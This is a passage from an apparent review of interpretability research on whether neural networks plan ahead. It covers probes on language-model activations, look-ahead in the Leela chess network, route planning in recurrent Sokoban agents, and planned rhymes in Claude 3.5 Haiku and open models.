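Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, set a much lower standard. They trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything, to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length;
- the number of reasoning steps;
- which animal would appear in a story;
- which option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning;
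- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct;
- whether its view of a factual statement would match the truth.

The probes beat chance on all six properties in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They also worked to some extent on datasets they were not trained on, and they predicted a response's length much better than the models did when asked. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan parts of a whole response as soon as they have read the prompt.

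But many of these properties depend on the prompt. A teacher who knows a question is hard can predict that a student will get it wrong, even though the student has not planned to. Similarly, a probe could predict a long response because the question calls for one. The even-number model would pass this kind of test too.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for another sentence introducing an animal. On Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, their probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, similar to the original result. They then took two prompts that led to different animals and, at every layer, copied the activations at the last token of one prompt into the other. If those activations had determined the animal, the story should have switched to the animal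 from the first prompt. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and the original animal usually stayed.

The first sentence may explain both results. It can affect the activations at the end of the prompt, where the probe reads them, and the model can also attend to it when it names an animal. The probe would then succeed even if the model never used the information at the end of the prompt. There is also little sign of backward planning, because the words before the animal were often general enough to fit other animals. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", but the same description would have fitted a cat.

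This experiment replaced the activations at only one position, so it does not rule out a plan spread over several. Dong and colleagues also say that further research must determine whether the representations they found influence the response. Their probes can predict a good deal about a response in advance, but this does not show that the models planned it.

Ma and Rui use separate terms for the two kinds of evidence. A "planning-compatible representation" is one that a probe can read, while a "causally active planning site" is a place where changing the activations redirects the output. In their study of rhyme, many models had a planning-compatible representation at the line break, but only one had a causally active planning site there. They also tested probes on ordinary text. The probes got worse at predicting the model's own words further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better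 than a guess based on word frequency. So models do not routinely hold easily readable information about the exact words they will write several tokens later.

### How far ahead, and how many routes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead the information in a model's activations extends. They trained small transformers, compressed groups of their activations into short codes, and calculated the mutual information between the codes:

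$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$

Mutual information is how much knowing code $A$ reduces uncertainty about code $B$, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. Here $A$ summarised the model's computation on the prompt, and $B$ summarised the activations from which the model later chose a particular token.

How far ahead the information extended depended on the task. In sentences from an invented grammar, it had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. In a path-finding task, the prompt listed connections between numbered points in random order, and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. When two points lay between the start and the goal, the prompt activations carried more information about the second than about the first. The model may work backwards from the goal, or the second point may be easier to work out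 from the list because it is next to the goal.

Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy, which shared no points that could explain a link between them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues took puzzles that the model solved and tested whether its activations also carried information about the correct route it had not taken. On short routes, the activations carried 7.60 times as much information about that route as about the decoy in models with ordinary training, and 6.29 times as much in models trained to predict several tokens at once. On long routes, the ratios fell to 1.45 and 1.82.

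This is closer to what Bush and colleagues require, because it suggests that the model has information about more than one usable option, but it does not show that the model compared them. A model that worked out which points lead to the goal would have information about both routes, even if it took the first one it found. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that mutual information does not directly measure planning, and they use it only for comparisons within each task.

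These tests differ in how much they can establish:

| Test | What passing it would show |
|---|---|
| A probe reads a later output from earlier activations | The activations contain information that predicts the output, as they would in the even-number model |
| A model predicts better with ordinary training than with myopic training | Some computation at earlier positions is there because it helps later ones, though it need not represent a future state |
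| Changing a representation changes a later word | The model uses the representation to produce that word (forward planning) |
| The same change also alters the words in between so that they fit the later word | The representation shapes what the model does now, which is enough for minimal foresight (backward planning) |
| The effect shrinks when researchers hold all other features fixed | The influence passes through further computation and is not just a direct link between two words |
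| Activations carry more information about an unused correct route than about a decoy | The model has information about more than one usable option |
| Changing the predicted result of one option changes which option the system takes | The system chooses by predicted consequences, as planning in the strict sense requires |

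## Future moves inside a chess network

Ruoss and colleagues' network played at grandmaster level against people without using search, but its results could not show whether it looked ahead to particular moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for such moves inside a network of similar strength. They used the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the search that normally accompanies it. Its developers had trained it to imitate the results of search, and on its own it reaches a Lichess rating above 2600.

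The network is a transformer with 15 layers whose tokens are the 64 squares of the board instead of words. Each square therefore has its own vector at every layer, and attention can carry information between any two squares. The network scores a move from only two of the final vectors, those for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves in the vectors of the squares those moves involve.

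### Finding positions that call for look-ahead

One of their puzzles has White to play and Black's king in the corner, on h8.

1. White moves a knight to g6, giving check.
2. Black has only one legal reply, which is to take the knight with a pawn. This opens the file in front of the king.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. Without that move, White would have lost a knight for nothing.

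The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move. Many were easy enough to solve from the look of the position, so they filtered these out with a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million. They discarded any puzzle in which the weak network gave more than a 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, so that they knew which line of play to look for. The weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the third move was predictable in principle. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%, so the results describe unusually tactical positions.

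They also used the weak network to choose what to patch in. Activation patching needs a second, "corrupted" position, and a random one would differ from the original in too many ways. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but barely affected the weak network's evaluation of it. From these, they used the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. In the knight puzzle, the changed square is h6, between h4 and the king, where a piece would block the rook's check. A network that judged the knight move by its immediate appearance could easily miss that block.

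This procedure favours positions in which look-ahead would be useful, but it does not guarantee the result, because the filters used only the networks' outputs and could not influence which squares mattered inside Leela.

### The square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on one square in one layer at a time. In the knight puzzle, h6 mattered most in an early layer and g6 in a late one. Both results were expected, because the two boards differ at h6 and the network computes the score of the knight's move partly from g6. But in a middle layer, the most important square was h4, even though nothing moves there on this turn and the square is the same on both boards.

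The same pattern appeared across the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect as a change in the log odds of the right move, which for a probability $p$ are

$\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$

In layer 10, patching the third move's target reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which multiplies the odds by $e^{-1.88} \approx 0.153$. If the network had given the right move a probability of 50%, the odds would fall from 1 to 0.153, and the probability to $0.153 / 1.153 \approx 13\%$. If the probability had started at 90%, the same reduction would leave it at about 58%, so the right move would still be the most likely.

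The comparison used the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, leaving out the changed square and the targets of the first and third moves. The average reduction in log odds for these squares was 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% only to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because it selects the strongest of 61 squares separately for every puzzle, whereas the third move's target is fixed in advance.

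The effects varied a good deal around these averages. In *38.3* (Filan, 2024), a podcast interview, Jenner says that some puzzles showed no effect, even after the filtering. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The two squares were the same in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6. The network may handle sacrifices in a special way, or look-ahead may just help it most in those positions.

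### Carrying information back to the first move

Information on h4 has to reach g6 to affect the choice of knight move. Each layer of Leela has 24 attention heads, each with its own pattern of links between squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time and found that L12H12 had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the strongest of its 4,096 links carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

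They then set this one link to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing all of the head's other 4,095 links had a much smaller effect. So the link matters a lot in a minority of puzzles, while in the rest the network must use other routes or rely less on the third move.

Other heads seem to compute what the later move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose links resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. For a possible rook move to h4, the "rook heads" could supply the squares the rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers took puzzles with longer solutions and cut the links leading out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads matching the piece that would land there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.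 Cutting the links in heads for other pieces had little effect.

This is some of the paper's best evidence for look-ahead. The heads that matter are those for a piece that has not yet reached the square, which is hard to explain if the network uses only the current position.

### Reading the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's target. They gave it the first move's target, $t_1$, and it estimated how likely each square $y$ was to be the third move's target, $t_3$:

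$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y \left( h_y^T U^T V h_{t_1} + c \right)$

Here $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the network's vectors for the two squares, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The softmax turns the scores for all the squares into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe could not have computed the answer from the position by itself.

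As with other probes, this does not show that the network uses the information. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed the network's play, but so did random changes. He also had no result showing that inserting a different later move changed the network's first move. Such a result would be more direct evidence that the represented move affects the choice, since patching shows only that important information is stored at the square.

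### Patterns that span several moves

A critic can accept all these findings and still deny that Leela looks ahead. In the comments on Jenner's post about the research, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), one reader argues that the network may have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. It could learn that a knight move to g6 tends to win when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn the exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to h6 or a black knight guards h4. Patching h4 would harm such a network too, because the pattern depends on that square.

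Jenner replies that patterns and algorithms lie on a spectrum. A network might learn this trick only for these squares, or for the mirror image as well, or for any capture on a square whose defending pawn cannot safely move. The more cases a rule covers, the more it resembles a general algorithm. He guesses Leela is somewhere in the middle. The reader answers that real look-ahead should find a checkmate even in a combination new to the network, because it would examine the position after each move.

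*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides evidence for both sides. It extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Probes could still find the target of the seventh move slightly better than they could in a random network, and patching it had a small effect, so the seventh move seems to be close to Leela's limit. L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move in some puzzles. It responded to similar arrangements of squares whether they occurred at moves one to three or three to five, which makes it more general than a memorised trick.

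However, the mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else, as in the knight puzzle. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in longer lines that do not end in checkmate. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a new square, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

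Look-ahead can be made of heuristics. Human players use them to decide which replies to consider, and AlphaGo's search relies on learned estimates at every step. Heuristics count as look-ahead if they produce information about a later move that the network then uses to choose the present one. A rule that goes straight from "king on h8, rook near the h-file" to "knight to g6" is not look-ahead, however many exceptions it has. If one part of the network identifies a rook move to h4, another computes what the rook would attack, and a third passes the result to g6, the network is looking ahead, even if each part works only in certain positions. The experiments with the piece heads and L12H12 fit the second description better.

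The reader's objection still limits the conclusion, because Leela may be unable to look ahead in combinations unlike those in its training. Its foresight would then be narrow, like AlphaGo's.

### One line of play or several

Planning in the strict sense also requires comparing options. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles with one clearly best line and did not test whether Leela compares it with others, so they call what they found look-ahead rather than search. In principle, a network could examine only one promising line and play a safe-looking move if that line failed. Jenner told Filan that he did not know whether Leela works forward from its available moves or backward from a checkmate it could reach to a move that prepares it.

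Jenner also tried a few puzzles in which either of two first moves began a winning sequence. Disrupting one of the moves left the network's evaluation of the position high, but disrupting both made it fall sharply. This would be expected if the network were comparing the moves, since a position is worth as much as its best move. But Jenner never tested this systematically, because such puzzles are hard to find automatically.

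Cruz tested the same idea on a larger scale. From about four million puzzles, he found 609 in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each led to a different, predictable third move. He then patched in activations from a board on which neither line worked well. Patching the target square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

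This suggests that the score of each first move depends on information about its own continuation. It does not show that the two lines influence each other inside the network. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one move makes the others more likely. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with one line, and the results Cruz reports come from groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles.

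In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. For each position, they identified the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's two top-ranked moves. On average, only about 7% of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. Switching off a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. BT4 therefore seems to score its options in parallel, with little interaction between them.

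A system can plan while scoring its options separately and comparing them only at the end, as long as each score reflects a predicted result. Lin and colleagues tested something close to this in a position where White's queen could give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. When they made the network, BT4, represent h7 as defended by a black rook, the probability of the capture fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. Whether Black can recapture is relevant to the result of the move, but the altered feature describes which squares the rook covers now, so the experiment does not show that BT4 represents the position after the capture.

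In many of the selected puzzles, Leela meets the first and third of Bush and colleagues' three conditions. It represents moves it has yet to make, and those representations affect its choice. The evidence for the second condition, that it evaluates several lines by their outcomes, is suggestive but limited. None of these experiments changed only the predicted result of one line, for instance from checkmate to a lost rook, to see whether the network switched to the other.

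Leela also differs from a person who plans because it does not carry a plan from one turn to the next. After Black takes the knight, the network receives the new board as input and has to find the rook move again. Its earlier representation of the rook on h4 helps it choose the knight move but does not cause the later rook move. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning would require the representation to do both, whereas minimal foresight requires only an effect on the present move.

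### Solutions the network finds and does not play

Look-ahead inside the network does not always determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) computed the move Leela would choose after each layer if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first after a middle layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

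In one example, Black can win by sacrificing a rook on g4. The table tracks the network's probabilities for this move and for the two safer rook moves that overtook it. The last column shows the network's estimate of Black's chance of winning after each move.

| Move | After layer 10 | After layer 12 | After layer 13 | Final output | Estimated chance of winning after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
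| Rook takes on g4 | 88.0% | 86.9% | 61.0% | 12.1% | 97.9% |
| Rook to f1 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 16.9% | 40.4% | 0.8% |
| Rook to h1 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 23.0% | 0.9% |

A middle layer could favour the right move without looking ahead. Early layers tend to favour captures, for example, and 77.9% of the solutions to the forgotten puzzles are captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and a probe could identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Zeroing the single link in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. The look-ahead seems to work much as it does when Leela solves the puzzle.

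The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela replaced it with a quiet move. Using an older Stockfish engine's scoring terms for things such as the safety of one's own king and the opponent's threats, Sandmann and colleagues found that later layers gave more weight to safety and less to attack. When they ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets, it put 93.1% of its weight on the right move, so training did not favor the shift in these positions. A preference for safety probably helps in most games and carries over to the rare positions where it is wrong.

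The researchers then steered the network just before its last layer, so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles whose answer no layer had found. Some of the improvement must therefore come from bolder play, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices, rather than from recovering answers the network had already computed. But the rate for forgotten puzzles in that set was much higher, at 62.4%, as one would expect if the preference for safety had been suppressing their answers.

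It is less clear that Leela foresaw the win in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues report that in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose. But they obtained those ratings by giving the network each new position as an input. The ratings therefore show that Leela recognises the better position once it is on the board, not that it predicted it beforehand, as a person does who sees that a sacrifice wins but loses their nerve. Before the rook sacrifice, Leela gave Black a 4.5% chance of winning and a 72.4% chance of losing. That estimate comes from the end of the network, so an earlier layer may have contained a better one, but nobody has shown this. The evidence supports saying that the network represented the follow-up to the sacrifice, but not that it knew the sacrifice would win.

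A system can have minimal foresight without using it successfully every time. Leela's solved puzzles are evidence that it has this capacity. In the forgotten puzzles, the representation of the third move still affects the output, but too weakly to decide it. In one checkmate puzzle, Leela gave the right move a 5.8% probability, and cutting the link from the third move reduced this to 1.0%. Leela would have played the wrong move either way, so a researcher who found the look-ahead and assumed it settled the choice would have mispredicted Leela's move.

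## Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

Unlike Leela, the Sokoban agent that Guez and colleagues built is recurrent, so it could form a plan early in a puzzle and keep it. It solved more puzzles when given extra time, but this may only have let information spread from one part of the board to another. Researchers have since looked for a plan inside agents of the same type.

### Why Sokoban rewards planning

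The agent has about 120 moves to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. Suppose one target is at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the entrance target earns an immediate reward but permanently seals the corridor. To solve such puzzles, the agent has to choose its first push based on what it will need to do much later.

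AlphaGo's programmers gave it the rules of Go, so it can compute the position that any move leads to. Other programs learn such a model from experience. As the survey *World Models* (2026) explains, model-free methods instead learn which actions bring the most reward. The Sokoban agent was trained with a model-free method, receiving a bonus for each box on a target, a larger one for finishing and a small penalty for every step. "Model-free" describes how its developers built and trained it, and the agent could still have learned to predict the consequences of its actions.

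### Two questions about every square

Bush and colleagues trained an agent that solved 97.3% of new puzzles. It has three layers, which it runs three times for each move, and they call each run a "tick". Every layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the board. They guessed that the agent would also store its plan square by square, so they trained probes to answer two questions about each square:

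- Will the agent step onto this square later and, if so, from which direction will it next arrive?
- Will the agent push a box off this square later and, if so, in which direction will the next one go?

The answer to each question is up, down, left, right or never. It depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers let the agent finish each puzzle and then labelled the earlier boards.

Most squares are "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used the F1 score,

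$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$

For the answer "up", $P$ is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and $R$ is the share of true "up" squares that it labels "up". A score of 1 is perfect. Using only the second layer's 32 numbers for a square, the probe for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. A baseline probe given only the contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When also given the eight neighbouring squares, it scored 0.40 to 0.42. The agent had therefore computed most of this information itself.

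Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of actions, such as "left in two steps, up in three". Probes for such a list did only slightly better than the baseline, even with access to a whole layer. The plan is more like a set of directions attached to squares on the board. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a similar probe predicted box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy.

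### Watching the plan grow

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board and watched the plan change from tick to tick. Some routes grew forward from boxes and others backward from targets until they met, and the agent often extended several routes at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which can be efficient because each half covers only part of the distance.

The researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and over that time the arrows became better predictions of what it later did. They then built corridor puzzles like the one above, in four lengths. Without extra time, the agent solved at least half of the puzzles with the shortest corridors, which were two squares long. It needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors. The arrows show why in several of these puzzles. A route grew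 back from the far end, and the first push changed once the route reached the entrance. The extra steps gave information time to cross the board, as a sceptic might say, and in these cases the information was a route.

Agents of this type sometimes gain time to plan even when no one makes them wait. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that the agent sometimes paced in a circle before making a push it could not undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

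Bush and colleagues also examined 50 versions of their agent from the first fifth of its training. The versions that benefited from extra time were those in which the probes could read the arrows well. This fits the idea that the agent uses extra time to improve its plan, but many abilities improve early in training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than an intervention.

### Making the agent take the longer route

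For their main intervention, Bush and colleagues designed 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the shorter option. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for an arrow at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle the long way. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random probes of similar strength. The table gives average success rates for five probes of each kind, with standard deviations for the random ones.

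| Layer | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random probes | Box route, trained probes | Box route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The random probes varied so widely that some must have succeeded quite often. This is less surprising in puzzles with only two routes, because anything that disturbs the short one may send the agent along the other. The evidence for box pushes is weakest in the first layer and much clearer in the third. Success also fell a lot when the researchers didn't mark the short route "never", especially for the agent's own path. But they marked only the start of the long route, and in the examples they show, the agent filled in the rest of the new plan itself.

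They also tried to improve the agent's play in 200 corridor puzzles that it never solved without extra time. They added an arrow into the corridor, an arrow pushing the nearby box out of the way, or both. At some layers, these hand-inserted pieces of a plan let the agent solve puzzles without the extra time. This would be hard to explain if the arrows only recorded a decision made elsewhere in the network.

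Interventions were less reliable on difficult puzzles that were not designed to test them. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, changing the arrow under a box changed the push as intended 49.3% of the time. The rate was 82.5% when the researchers counted success in any alternative direction that did not create an obvious dead end. For the agent's own movements, the corresponding rates were 7.1% and 20.7%. The agent seems to plan mainly where the boxes will go and then work out how to reach them.

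### How the network extends and abandons a route

Probes can show that a plan exists, but not how the network builds it. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights of another agent of this type. Each of the agent's three layers has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for every square. The paper labels 59 of the 96 channels "path channels". For example, a high value in a "box down" channel means that the agent will push a box down from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others later ones, so the agent can plan to push one box right from a square and another box down from the same square afterwards.

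The agent relies on what the path channels carry over from earlier moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed this longer-term memory, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random.

The network extends a route with kernels, small tables of weights that it applies at every square to combine the square's values with its neighbours'. If $d_{r,c}$ is the value for "box down" at row $r$ and column $c$, counting rows from the top, a much simplified version of one update is

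$d'_{r,c} = f\left(a\,d_{r,c} + b\,d_{r-1,c} + b'\,d_{r+1,c} - k\,s_{r,c} - m\,o_{r,c}\right)$

Here $s_{r,c}$ is the combined value for the other three directions, $o_{r,c}$ is 1 if there is an obstacle, $f$ limits the size of the result, and the other letters are positive weights. The $b$ term extends a route forward, because a box pushed down from the square above arrives at this one. The $b'$ term extends a route backward from a target. Other kernels let the route turn. The $k$ term makes the strongest direction suppress the others in the channels for the near future.

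The same kernels can undo a route. A wall produces a negative value, which the kernels pass back along the squares that led to it. In one large puzzle, the network traced a route back from the target to a junction. It first continued straight on, then turned and hit a wall. Negative values spread back to the junction and weakened that branch, and the network extended the other branch until it met the route growing from the box. Programmers call it backtracking when a search abandons a failed path and returns to an earlier choice.

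Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by making the negative values near the wall positive. The network no longer backtracked, and its plan ran straight through the wall. They then searched 512 puzzles for similar moments, when part of a plan had weakened sharply next to a negative value. Reversing that value's sign prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves, but in only 48.9% of cases in the channels for the near future. They suggest that the second figure is lower because negative values in those channels also play a part in competition between directions and in preventing dead ends.

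The kernels therefore contain part of a model of Sokoban. They encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it and that boxes cannot go through walls. The model is partial because the network treats each box separately and has no single representation of the whole board after a move.

### Whether the network evaluates its plans

Evaluating plans is the second of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning, and their own evidence that the agent does this is mostly qualitative. In one puzzle, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor that it would have blocked, then showed a longer route. In others, they showed two boxes going to the same target before one was redirected. The researchers write that the agent "appears to realize" that a plan will fail. They observed the change and inferred the realisation, as the witness to Romanes's orangutan did. They also chose these examples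 from puzzles they had designed themselves. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan used that route in only three of the five examples they show.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* is more sceptical. It reports finding no representation of how good each plan was and no sign that several complete plans existed at once. It concludes, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by comparing plans.

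The work on path channels suggests why they may have missed the evaluation. The values that represent a route also determine whether the network keeps it, so there may be no separate score for a probe to find. When the researchers reversed the values at the wall, changing the predicted result of one route from "blocked" to "open", the network kept a route it would otherwise have abandoned. This is close to the test that was missing for Leela.

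This evaluation is crude, however. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly finished routes for a box, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of completion. It chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first, which is usually the shortest because routes grow a little at each tick. It can reject a route for leading into a wall, but it does not estimate how many steps each working route will take.

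This is still a simple form of planning in the strict sense, since the network forms possible routes, drops some because of where they lead, and acts on one that remains. Someone who thinks planning requires comparing several workable plans could reasonably disagree.

### A strong case in a small world

This may be the strongest case for planning in a network that nobody programmed to search. The evidence from chess covers a few moves in selected puzzles, but here researchers can read a plan dozens of steps long, change it, and trace much of its construction to particular weights. Because those weights are the same for every puzzle, the explanation isn't limited to a single prompt, as an attribution graph is. Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels and similar kernels in four more separately trained agents. Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all three studies, so confirmation from an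 unconnected group would still be valuable.

The network has only about 1.3 million parameters. Sokoban also suits it unusually well, because the agent can see the whole board, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and every push has a predictable result. The network's layout matches the board square for square, which makes a plan of arrows easy to store. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a network without recurrence, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

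Even within Sokoban, the planning can continue when it serves no purpose. Bush and colleagues tested their network on boards with boxes and targets but no agent to push the boxes, and it still planned routes for the boxes. The researchers take this as a sign that the search is general, but it also means that the network can plan a push without representing whether an agent is there to make it.

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels, and they do not know how the agent decides when to switch boxes. Moving an obstacle or the agent slightly can change the plan for no apparent reason. On boards much larger than those used in training, the values fade after 10 to 15 squares and the plan stops growing. Multiplying some of the weights by 1.2 let the network solve one puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, but when they were multiplied by 1.4, its plan got stuck in a loop.

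## Planned rhymes in language models

The Sokoban agent stores its plan on an internal map of the board. A language model writing a couplet has no such map. If it plans at all, it may only choose a line's last word before writing the rest of the line. Researchers have looked for such plans in more than two dozen models, with conflicting results.

### Two ways to reach a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways Claude 3.5 Haiku could have completed the couplet about the carrot. It could have improvised, writing most of the second line without regard to the ending and then choosing a word that rhymed. Or it could have planned, identifying one or more possible rhymes before beginning the line and writing the line to lead up to one of them. The two accounts predict different results for only some experiments.

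| Experiment | If the model improvises | If the model plans |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the features at the line break | There may be features for the rhyme sound, but none for a particular rhyming word | There are features for particular rhyming words |
| Suppress those features at the line break | The ending stays the same | The ending changes |
| Compare the words before the ending | They do not prepare for the new ending | They change to suit the new ending |
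| Change the activations at the last word of the first line | The rhyme changes | The rhyme changes |

The last row matters because several studies intervene at that word. Even an improvising model needs the rhyme sound when it reaches the end of the second line, and it can get that sound from the first line through attention. Changing the activations at "grab it" could therefore change the rhyme much as editing the prompt would. A new rhyme is better evidence of planning if the words before it also change to fit it.

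### The line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" back through an attribution graph and found that important parts of the path ran through the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then strengthened "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the end of the line to produce "rabbit".

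"Rabbit" and "habit" have their sound in common. The association between carrots and rabbits cannot explain the presence of "habit", since carrots have little to do with habits.

To find out where these features matter, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and inserted a "green" feature from another poem, at one position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The "green" feature responds to the word in many other texts, even when it is misspelled, so its label does not depend on its role in the poem.

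The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break strengthened features that are usually active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains neither a rabbit nor a comparison. This is evidence of backward planning across most of a line, which is foresight by the minimal definition.

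The experiments are weaker evidence that the model chose between the words. Two candidate rhymes were active, and the model used the second when the researchers suppressed the first, "rabbit". But "rabbit" may have won only because the word "carrot" gave it extra support. The experiments do not show that the model predicted what kind of line each word would lead to and compared the results.

Lindsey and colleagues then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line on the inserted word in 70% of cases, even where the word broke the rhyme. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which the model normally followed with a line ending in "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the earlier words lead naturally to "green". In another poem, about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful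 and green", where almost any adjective would have fitted. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". The 70% figure counts line endings and does not measure how often the model adapted the rest of the line to them.

Inserting a word shows that the model can write towards a target that researchers supply, but not that it usually sets one for itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some features, or that the model does not always plan.

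### Changing the rhyme in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are private, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, developed a simpler test and applied it to 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and collected 105 first lines for each, of which they used 85 to work out how to steer the models and 20 to test the steering. To steer a model from sound $A$ to sound $B$, they calculated

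$v = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_B - \bar{h}_A)$

where $\bar{h}_A$ and $\bar{h}_B$ are the average activations for the two sets of 85 lines at one layer and position. They then added $v$ to the model's activations at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

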